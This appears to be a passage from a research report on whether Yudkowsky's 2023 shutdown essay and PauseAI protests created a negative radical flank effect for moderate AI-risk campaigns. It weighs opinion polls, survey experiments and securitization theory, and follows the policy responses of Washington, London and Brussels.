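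Clark comes close to making the negative argument, and he is well placed to make it. But his list of troubling ideas includes licenses for AI developers, limits on openly released models and new government agencies, as well as a worldwide shutdown. Altman had endorsed licenses, and the signers of the pause letter had asked for new regulators. If those proposals also provoke a counterreaction, the moderates could have provoked one without a radical flank. Clark also works for a company that would have to obtain any license required of AI developers.

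A year later, Clark (2025), in *Import AI 410*, wrote that people who expect AI to end the world "often don’t recognize how completely crazy they sound". He imagines a senior official who is already thinking about a land war in Europe, rising prices and terrorist plots. A worried young person with a PhD comes in and says that something like a god will arrive within two years and that everyone will die unless the official deals with it now. The visitor is polite, qualified and inside the building, but the official is still overwhelmed by the claim and by how much any response would cost. Both problems would remain without the protesters. In another issue, Clark criticized people who make overconfident statements about AI policy but explicitly exempted Yudkowsky's institute, saying its staff had thought about the subject for decades and reached a coherent position.

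PauseAI worried its allies for a different reason, its resemblance to other activist groups. *Don't Associate AI Safety With Activism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the public has learned to associate activists with attacking works of art, blocking roads and lying about opponents. The writer supports PauseAI's goal, has found its members good and thoughtful, and says the group does none of these things. But the writer argues that by adopting the slogans and look of groups that do, PauseAI makes people trust arguments for AI safety less. One commenter replied that the post raised a fair question but was too shallow to change anyone's mind.

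For PauseAI to make the whole warning look extreme, people's distrust of art vandals would have to spread to PauseAI and then to scientists such as Hinton. The survey about Just Stop Oil makes that doubtful. Activists who blocked a motorway apparently did not reduce support for Friends of the Earth, so a group that only resembles them ought to be less likely to harm its allies. But Friends of the Earth was an old and familiar charity, while few people in 2023 knew of any moderate organization concerned with AI.

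### Small protests and first impressions

The most interesting of the insiders' fears comes from that unfamiliarity. In the discussion of *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy*, also on LessWrong, a participant predicted that many people would first hear about the extinction risk from "those crazy fringe protestors" and that this would sabotage every later attempt to persuade them. Others call this inoculation, meaning that hearing a weak version of an argument from unimpressive people makes the public resist it when someone better qualified presents it. The participant thought a protest was especially likely to have this effect because passers-by see that a crowd is angry long before they find out whether its members are sensible.

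Holly Elmore, who organizes the American protests, answered that this claim of backfiring was "baseless" and that small protests are the only way to get to big ones. Neither side had much evidence. Elmore admitted that there was no great dataset and that nobody would ever establish the causes experimentally. Another participant, who had joined large protests over internet freedom and a railway station in Germany, didn't remember months of small protests before them. This person thought that a movement that stays small for many months probably won't take off, and that it might inoculate people slightly.

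A third participant defended Elmore by noting that the German protesters could draw on a long tradition of environmental campaigning. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, that tradition helped produce mass protests in Germany, while countries without a strong movement had almost none. A small group might therefore be worth having because it is ready when something goes wrong. Elmore put attendance in San Francisco at a steady 25 to 40, which is consistent with both that hope and the pessimist's view.

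An experienced canvasser in the same discussion said that a quarter to half of the people who stop to talk are open to the idea of extinction risk or have already heard of it, and that most of the rest don't actively disagree. People who stop are presumably friendlier than those who walk past. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory thought activism would not really work until the public was better informed, but that activist groups were helpful because they inform people. The Observatory's director had written an article with PauseAI's Meindertsma.

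A large inoculation effect is unlikely for 2023 in particular. PauseAI's founder recalled that almost all media had covered the pause letter and the extinction statement. PauseAI's protests that year could reach a few hundred pedestrians and the readers of a handful of articles, and the first protests came after Hinton's resignation had been in the news, so very few people can have first encountered the idea at a protest.

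Other insiders feared that activism would harm the field itself. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo conceded that climate activists had succeeded in getting money into renewable energy, but doubted that AI safety research would respond the same way. He did not want to trade a culture of understanding the situation clearly for better activism. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* adds that activists tend to spread stories about enemies because such stories attract attention. That would matter if researchers at the laboratories, who were among the extinction statement's most valuable signers, came to feel that they were the enemy.

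In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht expected that advocates who stir up the public would be unable to control what they had started. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published after the 2026 attack on Altman's home, argues nearly the opposite, that specialists sounded the alarm before they had built a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into ordinary politics.

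Gabriel Alfour, who devised a campaign to brief lawmakers for the advocacy group ControlAI, thinks the worry about respectability is based on a factual mistake. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) says that most policymakers and members of the public have never heard of the risk of extinction from AI, but that policy organizations behave as though these people had heard the case and found it unconvincing. If he is right, most lawmakers can't have turned against the pause letter because of Yudkowsky's remark about airstrikes, since they knew about neither. However, promoting his own campaign may bias him, and the few officials who did follow AI in 2023 may have mattered more than the rest.

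### Hostility with other causes

Some of the fiercest critics of the pause letter would have attacked it just as strongly if Yudkowsky had not called for a shutdown that week. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, whose well-known paper on the dangers of language models is cited in the letter's first footnote, responded with a joint statement on 31 March. They objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks from powerful digital minds and neglected the harm that companies were already doing, for example by exploiting workers and flooding the world with synthetic text.

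The extinction statement also sounded alarming on its own, apart from Yudkowsky's essay. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it and was surprised by headlines in the New York Times and on the BBC about AI leading to extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) explained that he did not think AI might wipe out humanity. He had understood the statement to mean that the risk was comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, and so worth taking seriously but "not something to panic over". The journalists had only repeated the word "extinction" from the statement itself. Since even a signer found the resulting coverage excessive, there is little need to blame an essay Yudkowsky had published two months earlier.

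Other opponents objected to even a milder form of the remedy. In *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar mentions nuclear war but sets it aside to attack the moratorium itself, which he says would require a global authority able to look into every data center. The signers of the pause letter also wanted verification, so a weaker form of his objection applies to them.

A simpler explanation for official reluctance is that AI did not yet look very dangerous. Amodei wrote in 2026 that AI had resembled the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency to people who judged it by what it could do at the time, and that most policymakers were hard to convince of anything but a hands-off approach. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has his own reasons to remember it that way, but an official who saw a clever chatbot could find talk of human extinction far-fetched without any influence from radicals.

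Some hostility is harder to trace to a source. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) describes the pause letter as a call to stop "before runaway AI destroyed humanity", and observes that humans are still around. That description is starker than the letter's own wording. The critic may have confused the letter with Yudkowsky's prediction, remembered the extinction statement, or taken literally the letter's line about nonhuman minds that might replace us.

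Yudkowsky can fairly be blamed for the association with violence. Nobody else had brought up airstrikes, and without them Andreessen would have needed another pretext for treating the signers of a one-sentence statement as part of a dangerous cult. PauseAI is much harder to blame, since neither Andreessen nor the headline writers mentioned it. None of these critics names a lawmaker, donor or potential signer who backed away from either statement because of the essay or the protests. Some may have done so quietly, since people seldom announce such decisions. But the heads of three leading laboratories signed the one-sentence statement, which used the word "extinction", two months after the headlines about bombing data centers.

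## What opinion polls and experiments can show

People who quietly turned against the pause letter because of Yudkowsky had no reason to tell a journalist, but they might have told a pollster. American pollsters asked about a pause and about extinction many times in 2023. Most respondents favored a pause, and nearly half said they were concerned that AI would end the human race. So Yudkowsky's talk of airstrikes did not turn most Americans against a pause. His shutdown essay may still have raised or lowered support for the letter, but the polls can't show this because nobody knows what the figures would have been without it.

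### The polls of 2023

On 3 April 2023, five days after the letter and the essay reached the public, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". The question first described the letter, including how many technology leaders had signed it and the risks they feared. Sixty-nine percent supported the pause, 13 percent opposed it and 18 percent were unsure. Nineteen percent were very concerned that AI would end the human race, and 27 percent were somewhat concerned.

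After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. This time YouGov asked about extinction before mentioning a pause, listed eight other ways humanity might end, and let respondents say that AI could not possibly cause human extinction. Again, 46 percent were concerned.

That figure is less reliable than it looks. In the same poll, 25 percent were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race. Fewer people were concerned about human extinction in general (43 percent) than about extinction by AI, although extinction in general includes extinction by AI.

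YouGov also used the second poll to test whether the description of the letter had pushed people toward a pause. It randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. Support was 57 percent when the question didn't mention the letter, 61 percent with the original wording, and 60 percent when the question also included what critics of the letter had said. With about 330 respondents per version, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

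The think tank Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults in mid-April, showing them technology leaders' views for and against a pause. It estimated that 51 percent of the public supported a pause and 25 percent opposed it. Only 4 percent picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42 percent picked nuclear war. Rethink Priorities warned that there might be "little mass appeal" for positions more extreme than the public's own.

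One earlier poll supports that warning. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated until January 2024, includes a survey of 2,052 people by the polling firm Public First, dated 19 March 2023. Ten days before Yudkowsky's essay, 24 percent thought banning new research into AI was a good idea and 48 percent thought it was a bad one. For a new regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, 50 percent thought it was a good idea and 23 percent a bad one. The question about a research ban is the closest any of these pollsters came to Yudkowsky's demand before he made it in TIME. Repeating it in April would have provided a very useful comparison, but the list shows no repeat.

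In August, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, published *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023), which presented a survey of 1,001 voters that YouGov had carried out for it in July. According to AI Impacts, 49 percent supported "a legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research and 25 percent opposed it. Supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one even though this proposal was firmer than the voluntary halt that the pause letter's signers preferred.

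| Dates in 2023 | Pollster and sample | Question | For or concerned (%) | Against or not concerned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | YouGov, 20,810 adults | Six-month pause, after a description of the letter | 69 | 13 |
| 3 April | YouGov, same adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46 | 40 |
| 7–11 April | YouGov, a third of 1,000 citizens | Six-month pause, after a description of the letter | 61 | 19 |
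| 7–11 April | YouGov, another third | Six-month pause, letter not mentioned | 57 | 22 |
| 7–11 April | YouGov, all 1,000 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46 | 47 |
| Mid-April | Rethink Priorities, 2,444 adults | Pause, with both sides' views | 51 | 25 |
| 1–5 June | YouGov, 2,000 citizens | Six-month pause, letter not mentioned | 56 | 20 |
| 1–5 June | YouGov, same citizens | Agreement with the extinction statement | 55 | 18 |
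| 2–3 June | Rethink Priorities, 2,407 adults | Agreement with the extinction statement | 59 | 26 |
| 18–21 July | Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 1,001 voters | Agreement with the extinction statement | 70 | 11 |
| 18–21 July | Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, same voters | Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49 | 25 |
| Late August | YouGov, 1,000 citizens | Six-month pause | 57 | 19 |

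### Questions that pollsters repeated

Most rows of the table can't be compared with one another, so they don't form a history of opinion. The three results for the extinction statement are an example. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) found in the first days of June that 55 percent of citizens agreed with the statement. Seven weeks later, 70 percent of voters polled by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute agreed with the same sentence. Chance can't explain a gap of 15 points between samples this large. But the July poll left out people who don't vote, and it included many other questions about the dangers of AI, which may have made respondents more worried. Those differences probably explain more of the gap than any real change in opinion.

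Comparing support over time requires asking the same kind of people the same question in the same way. The plain question about a six-month pause comes close to meeting this standard. Support was 57 percent in April, 56 percent in June and 57 percent in August. During those months PauseAI held its first ten official protests, the Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement, and Marc Andreessen attacked the "doomers". None of this visibly changed support for a pause. But only about 330 people answered the plain question in April, so the polls could have missed a shift of five points in either direction by June.

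Support on the original wording fell from 69 to 61 percent in about a week, more than chance would normally produce. A negative radical flank effect could explain the fall, but so could changes in the second poll, in which YouGov asked the question later in the questionnaire and interviewed citizens instead of all adults. Both polls also came after the essay. For the essay to explain the fall, most of its effect would have had to come after 3 April and then stop, because answers to the plain question held steady from the second week of April.

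Rethink Priorities asked Americans in April and again in June, after the extinction statement, how much they worried about AI in their daily lives. The share who worried only a little or not at all was about 71 percent in April and 68 percent in June. Rethink Priorities calculated that a randomly chosen American in June had a 52 percent chance of being more worried than one in April, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

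All of these series began after the essay, but a few others began before it. The cleanest of those concerns a new regulator, which the pause letter had requested. According to AI Impacts, the progressive polling group Data for Progress asked likely voters about a dedicated federal agency for AI on 24 March and again on 9 September 2023. Both times, 62% supported the agency and 27% opposed it. This is the best evidence that the events of that spring did not badly discredit the moderates' milder demands. It can't rule out a change of less than about four points, and a loss caused by the essay could have canceled out a gain caused by the letter. AI Impacts also cautions that Data for Progress may choose which surveys to release.

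In January 2023, Monmouth University telephoned 805 Americans and found 55 percent in favor of a federal agency for AI. In April, Rethink Priorities asked an online sample almost the same question and found 70 percent in favor. Because the two polls recruited their samples differently, the 15-point gap is not reliable evidence that opinion shifted that much.

Concern about AI rose sharply in 2023. Pew Research Center, which is independent of the AI companies and the campaigners, has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the week from 31 July 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The second survey had 11,201 respondents, and the share who had heard "a lot" about AI had grown from 26 to 33 percent (Pew Research Center, 2023).

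Pew's measure has hardly moved since then and stood at 52 percent again in June 2026. Other recent polls show different trends. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent a year earlier. Gallup (2026), in research with Bentley University, put the share who think AI does more harm than good at 39 percent, up from 31 percent in 2025 but about the same as the 40 percent of 2023. Gallup's figure is much lower than Quinnipiac's partly because Gallup also lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. These polls show no sign that the radicals of 2023 did lasting damage to public concern about AI, but none of the three questions mentions a pause or extinction.

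### Why the polls cannot isolate the essay

If YouGov had asked its question about extinction on 28 March as well as on 3 April, with 20,000 people each time, it could have measured a change as small as one percentage point. But it could not have determined whether the letter or the essay caused the change, because both reached the public on the same day and much of the coverage of one mentioned the other. The release of GPT-4 two weeks earlier could also have affected opinion, as could many people's first experience of using a chatbot. If the second poll had been held later, Hinton's resignation, Altman's appearance in the Senate and the extinction statement could have affected the result too.

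Six months after the pause letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) argued that the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI, and mentioned voters' growing concern in the polls. That may well be right, but someone could cite the same polls to credit Yudkowsky, or to argue that ChatGPT had frightened people without help from him or the letter.

Researchers could have made some progress by comparing people who had heard of the essay with people who hadn't, much as Social Change Lab did with Just Stop Oil. But no published poll from 2023 seems to have included a question about whether people knew of Yudkowsky or PauseAI. Morning Consult asked 2,203 adults how much they had seen, read or heard about artificial general intelligence in its *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), conducted from 3 to 6 April, and could easily have asked the same about Yudkowsky.

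The pollster would also need to include an invented name to catch people who claim to have heard of everything. When Caltech researchers surveyed registered voters about technology companies, only 1.8 percent said they had heard of a fictional firm called Moros, whereas about 60 percent had claimed to know Social Change Lab's invented organization. The lower figure suggests that a careful survey can probably measure awareness of a little-known group.

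Probably very few Americans had heard of Yudkowsky or PauseAI. In April 2023, Otto Barten's Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans to name three things that could cause human extinction within a century. *AI X-risk in the News* reports that 12.3 percent included AI, up from 6.9 percent in December 2022. Someone who had just read in Yudkowsky's essay that "literally everyone on Earth will die" would quite likely have named AI. The essay therefore probably reached only a small part of the public, even among people who answer surveys online.

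### How large a poll would have to be

A pollster might survey 1,000 people before an event and another 1,000 after it, with support near 50 percent. The standard error of each result, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the polls is √2 times as large, about 2.2 points. The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 4.4 points. If the polls showed a three-point rise in support, the pollster could not tell whether opinion had changed.

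During the motorway blockade by Just Stop Oil, support for Friends of the Earth rose by 2.6 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of that size, each poll would need

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.026² ≈ 5,800 people.

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual standard for ruling out chance, and 0.84 to the 80 percent chance of success. Only YouGov's poll of 3 April and Pew's summer survey had at least 5,800 respondents. Even that figure is too low, because pollsters weight some respondents more than others to make a sample resemble the country, which makes the result less precise. In YouGov's June poll, weighting widened the margin of error from 2.2 to 2.6 points. With similar weights, each poll would need about 8,000 people.

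The calculation also assumes that the event reached everyone. If only one American in ten had heard of the shutdown essay, and it moved their support for a pause by 2.6 points, national support would move by 0.26 points. Detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes a sample 100 times as large, so each poll would need about 580,000 people. The flat results of 2023 are therefore very weak evidence about how the essay affected the people who knew of it. They are better evidence that it did not transform national opinion, though so large a change was never likely.

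Surveying the same people twice requires far fewer respondents than surveying two separate samples. Someone who supports a pause in March will usually still support one in April, so most of the variation between people cancels out when their answers are compared. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two sets of answers, about 1,200 people would be enough to detect a 2.6-point shift. Social Change Lab used this method for the motorway blockade, but pollsters couldn't plan it for Yudkowsky's essay because they didn't know the essay was coming.

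### Americans who read the essay

The Existential Risk Observatory also ran a more direct test in April 2023, using seven small surveys of about 50 Americans each. It questioned people before and after they read or watched a media item about AI. One item was Yudkowsky's shutdown essay. The others included a CNN interview with the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a CNBC interview with the psychologist Gary Marcus, and a calmer TIME essay by Barten and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

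People who read Yudkowsky raised their estimate of the chance of human extinction by 11 percentage points on average, the largest increase for any item. Readers of the calmer TIME essay raised theirs by about 4 percentage points. But concern about the risk rose by 1.3 points in both groups, on a scale from 0 to 10.

The policy results are more relevant to the pause letter, because the Existential Risk Observatory asked about the letter's demand, not Yudkowsky's. *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* reports that support for a government-imposed pause on training systems beyond GPT-4 rose in every group except one that had seen a Fox News item. Across all groups, the share answering "yes" rose from 22 to 35 percent. Participants also rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a temporary halt. Ratings rose by 1.5 points among Yudkowsky's readers,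 tied with Russell's viewers for the largest increase.

An essay that called for airstrikes apparently made its readers more interested in voting on a temporary halt. This quantitative result agrees with what the four friends on the Effective Altruism Forum said, and goes against the idea that anyone who encountered Yudkowsky's demands would also reject a milder one.

This evidence is weak, however. The surveys had no control group that read something unrelated, and people who have just read an alarming article can guess which answer the researchers hope for. The gap between the TIME essays was 7 points. Chance could produce a gap of up to 8 points between two groups of 50 if individual changes in the extinction estimate varied by about 20 points, which is a guess. A commenter pointed out that people on Prolific, the website that supplied the participants, are more liberal and educated than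 the country's population. The Observatory campaigns for action on the risk, and its director wrote one of the essays in the comparison.

These people also read the whole essay, whereas a voter who saw only a headline about bombing data centers got the demand without the arguments for it. The Observatory did not ask anyone to judge the letter or its signers, so the surveys can't separate a radical flank effect from ordinary persuasion. Yudkowsky may have convinced some people that AI is dangerous, which would make them favor any restriction.

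### Experiments on AI messages in 2026

In March 2026, Social Change Lab published a much larger, preregistered experiment on how to move people to act. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to do something about them. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation during the study, so it measured action as well as stated willingness.

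Extinction's score of 14 puts it far below the other harms as a reason for acting, though the score is not the percentage of people who would act. Nearly half of Americans had said in 2023 that they were concerned about extinction, so concern about it evidently does not readily lead to action.

Social Change Lab's participants responded weakly to the subject of extinction without reading about Yudkowsky or a protest. This bears on the argument for a negative flank effect, because radicals are easy to blame when the public responds weakly to a warning about extinction. Some participants may already have had an unfavorable impression of "doomers", so the trial doesn't rule out that radicals contributed to the weak response. But it suggests that the extinction statement would have had trouble drawing large numbers of people to protests even without them.

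Another complaint, which Meyer made about the extinction statement, was that such warnings distract people from harms already happening. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Meyer seems to have been wrong about the public, but newspapers have limited space and may still have neglected those harms.

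In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 to study what happens when politicians take up AI. A control group read no political message. Everyone else read a fictitious politician's statement about AI and the economy, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of lost jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers.

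In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Participants could also choose among three petitions on Change.org, and 45 percent of the control group said they would sign one. But the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points. The statements also drew people away from the more extreme petitions. The pessimistic statement affected optimists most and the optimistic statement affected pessimists most, so the two camps moved closer together.

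The most useful result for interpreting the polls of 2023 is the gap between intention and action. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43 percent of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did so when they had to click through to the website, even though signing was free and nearly effortless. The 69 percent support for a pause in a single online poll question is therefore weak evidence of how many people would telephone a legislator.

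The study with "politicizing AI" in its title did not test Holly Elmore's worry that a pause would become a partisan cause. Its fictitious politicians belonged to no real party, and they talked about the economy instead of survival. Neither Battiston and colleagues nor Social Change Lab varied whether participants also heard from a more radical group, so neither experiment measured a radical flank effect.

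### An experiment on the radical flank of AI safety

Researchers could test the question directly by applying the method of Simpson and colleagues to the real texts of 2023. Every participant would read one randomly chosen item, then a short, accurate news report about the pause letter.

| Item read before the report on the pause letter | What it would test |
|---|---|
| A story unrelated to AI | Opinion of the letter with no other warning |
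| A second moderate statement about AI | Whether any extra warning helps |
| Yudkowsky's demands in his own words, with the treaty and the airstrikes | A radical agenda |
| A headline saying that an AI expert wants to bomb data centers | The misquotation |
| A report on a small, lawful PauseAI protest | The protests |

Including the unrelated story would allow a comparison between having a radical ally and having none, which Simpson and colleagues lacked. Comparing responses to Yudkowsky's own words with responses to the headline would show whether any damage comes from the proposal or from how others retold it.

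Afterwards, participants would say whether they supported a six-month pause, how extreme they found the letter and how much they trusted its signers. They could then sign a real petition. It would also help to include an open question. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked people to explain their view of the extinction statement and sorted the objections by theme. If participants who had read the headline wrote that the letter's signers wanted to bomb things, that would show assimilation.

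Half of the participants should read about the letter two weeks after the first item, to test whether a delay favors assimilation, as Simpson and colleagues suspected. Detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, the size they found for radical tactics, requires about 800 people per group. Five items and two delays make ten groups, or 8,000 people before allowing for those who don't come back. Battiston and colleagues recruited more than that. Detecting an effect on the petition would require a still larger sample, because so few people follow through.

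Officials are harder to recruit. Two surveys of local elected officials in the United States reached 524 people in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The first took place before ChatGPT's release, so comparing them can't isolate the essay's effect any better than comparing Pew's surveys can. If researchers split 500 such officials into two groups, they could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.25 standard deviations or larger, which is nearly twice the effect Simpson and colleagues found among the public. There are even fewer legislative aides who work on technology.

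The other difficulty is that the public has become more aware of AI's extinction risk since March 2023, so researchers can no longer recruit participants who represent the public of that time. When the essay was new, 12 percent of people named AI unprompted as a cause of extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory's later surveys, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* and *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, track the growth in that share. Researchers could recreate the public's earlier unfamiliarity with the subject by inventing a technology, with cautious scientists and a critic who demands a shutdown as Yudkowsky did, and telling participants afterwards that it was fictional.

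## Accepting the danger without accepting the remedy

The polls of 2023 mostly surveyed people who had no power to stop a training run. Several of the officials, legislators and laboratory heads who did have that power said publicly that AI might end humanity. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in a review of research on AI and existential risk. In the same speech, she offered start-ups time on Europe's supercomputers to train AI models.

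She may not have seen any contradiction, since the signers hadn't asked anyone to stop training AI systems. An official can believe the warning and still reject a halt, so Yudkowsky and PauseAI could have affected the belief, the rejection, both or neither.

### Moral and formal support

*The Audience in Securitization Theory* (Wertman and Kaunert, 2022) explains that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde count a securitizing move as successful only if the audience accepts both the threat and the extraordinary measure. Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, treats these as two stages and applies them to Britain's decision to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In the identification stage, the public can give "moral" support by agreeing that something is a security matter. In the mobilization stage, which Roe considers more important, parliament gives or withholds "formal" support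 for the extraordinary means. Support is only rhetorical if it ends at identification, and becomes active when those who control the means agree to use them.

Many Britons thought Saddam Hussein was dangerous and still opposed invading Iraq. Perhaps a million people marched against it in London in February 2003. A month later the House of Commons voted for war by 412 to 149, and British troops went in. Tony Blair could legally have sent them without a vote, but he had promised one and could hardly have continued if he had lost.

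By contrast, the American Total Information Awareness program, a Pentagon plan to search huge databases for signs of terrorism, failed to win approval in the same year. Wertman and Kaunert cite Mark Salter's finding that the defense secretary, the Pentagon's research agency and a review committee all supported it but the Senate refused. The senators objected to the remedy, since hardly any of them can have doubted that terrorism was a threat less than two years after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

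In both cases a government was asking for permission. In spring 2023, outsiders were asking governments and companies to act, so the people whose formal support mattered would also have to carry out the measure and take the blame for it.

### Whose consent each text needed

| | Extinction statement | Pause letter | Shutdown essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Human extinction | Loss of control of civilization, among others | The death of everyone on Earth, as the likeliest result |
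| Rank | Beside pandemics and nuclear war | None given | Above a full nuclear exchange |
| Measure | None | A halt of at least six months | An indefinite worldwide halt, with airstrikes if necessary |
| Formal support needed | Nobody's | The laboratories', or governments' if they refused | That of governments, including allied nuclear powers |

Yudkowsky made the most complete securitizing move of the three, because a government that accepted all of it would have known what to do next. He also needed the most people to agree, since a president who believed everything he said about the danger could still lack the votes for a treaty or allies willing to bomb a data center.

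The pause letter's signers asked for much less than emergency powers, even when they proposed a government moratorium as a fallback. In 2019, regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for much longer than six months under ordinary aviation law. No American regulator had similar authority over AI, so Congress would probably have had to create it, but the measure would have been familiar.

It is debatable whether the extinction statement's signers left open what measures should follow. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analyzes 25 American texts from government, technical organizations and the press. It distinguishes the language of threat, which justifies exceptional steps such as secrecy, from the language of risk, which justifies precautions and safety margins. It classes the extinction statement as threat language because the signers named extinction,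 called for urgent action and compared AI with dangers that have historically led to exceptional measures. The paper calls the statement macrosecuritization, a securitizing move on behalf of something larger than a state, in this case humanity.

They are right about how the danger is presented, but the comparison with pandemics doesn't imply a particular government policy. Governments have answered pandemics with both lockdowns and vaccine stockpiles, and a signer could support either. According to Fortune (2023), the Center for AI Safety's stated aim was to "open up discussion".

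Others soon proposed remedies, which the statement had left out. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from October, cites the statement and the three chief executives' signatures as evidence of the danger, then proposes that frontier AI development take place in a secure international facility, which the executives had not agreed to by signing. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, whose center had organized the statement, published a plan with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, compares its mechanism to mutually assured destruction. States would deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, with attacks on data centers as a late resort. Hendrycks, the organizer of the mildest text, was thus discussing the most notorious measure in Yudkowsky's essay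 two years after it appeared, but as deterrence between rivals rather than a way to enforce a worldwide ban.

### The White House and Congress

The White House first responded to both the pause letter and Yudkowsky's prediction by pointing to its "comprehensive process". In July, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the administration to have their systems tested before release, partly by outsiders.

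On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set the year's strongest American rules on AI. The order required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations in total, and to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of safety tests (Federal Register, 2023). Yudkowsky had considered exempting biology from his ban, but the order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

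Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report its location and total power. Running at full speed, such a cluster would reach the model threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or a little under twelve days.

Biden's reporting requirement is close to the tracking of large pools of computing power that the pause letter's signers had requested. It is much further from Yudkowsky's ceiling, although both involve a limit measured in computation. A laboratory that crossed Biden's threshold had to file a report but could keep training, whereas Yudkowsky's plan would have required it to stop.

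The order is hard to classify because Biden used emergency law to require paperwork. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law, for the reporting duties. He cited a national emergency over hacking, which Barack Obama had declared in 2015, for planned rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note to clients, points out that presidents usually address such orders to officials and agencies, but Biden also imposed obligations directly on private companies.

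Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells nevertheless consider the reporting duties compatible with normal politics, since drug makers and the aviation industry have similar ones. "Risk" accounted for 42 percent of the passages they coded in Biden's order and "militarization" for under 2 percent. They think registering, monitoring and controlling every system above a certain capability would probably require an audience to first accept AI as a security threat. They seem right to classify the reporting duties as normal politics. A president who wants to regulate quickly without Congress has to use existing laws, so Biden's use of the Defense Production Act is weak evidence that he saw an emergency. The order does mention AI evading human control, but in a definition that also covers help with weapons and cyberattacks.

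Congress took the danger less seriously and did less about it. At the Senate hearing in May, Richard Blumenthal read out Sam Altman's old remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. By September, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley were proposing licenses for advanced models and an independent body to oversee them, but Congress passed no law on frontier AI that year. In December, the Senate held a closed forum whose title mentioned "doomsday scenarios". One of the invited speakers was Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of Yudkowsky's institute, which suggests that the essay had not made Yudkowsky's circle too extreme for senators to listen to.

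### London, Brussels and the laboratories

On 29 March, the day TIME published the shutdown essay, the British government published a plan for what it called a pro-innovation approach to AI, with no new regulator. It announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models in April and the summit in June. In an October speech, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement. He also said people didn't need to lose sleep over the risk and that Britain would not rush to regulate.

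At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic" harm. Several companies agreed that governments could test new models, and Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do so. This is the clearest case of support with strong identification but weak mobilization. Sunak accepted the warning about extinction more openly than almost any other leader, but he created a summit and an institute without passing a law.

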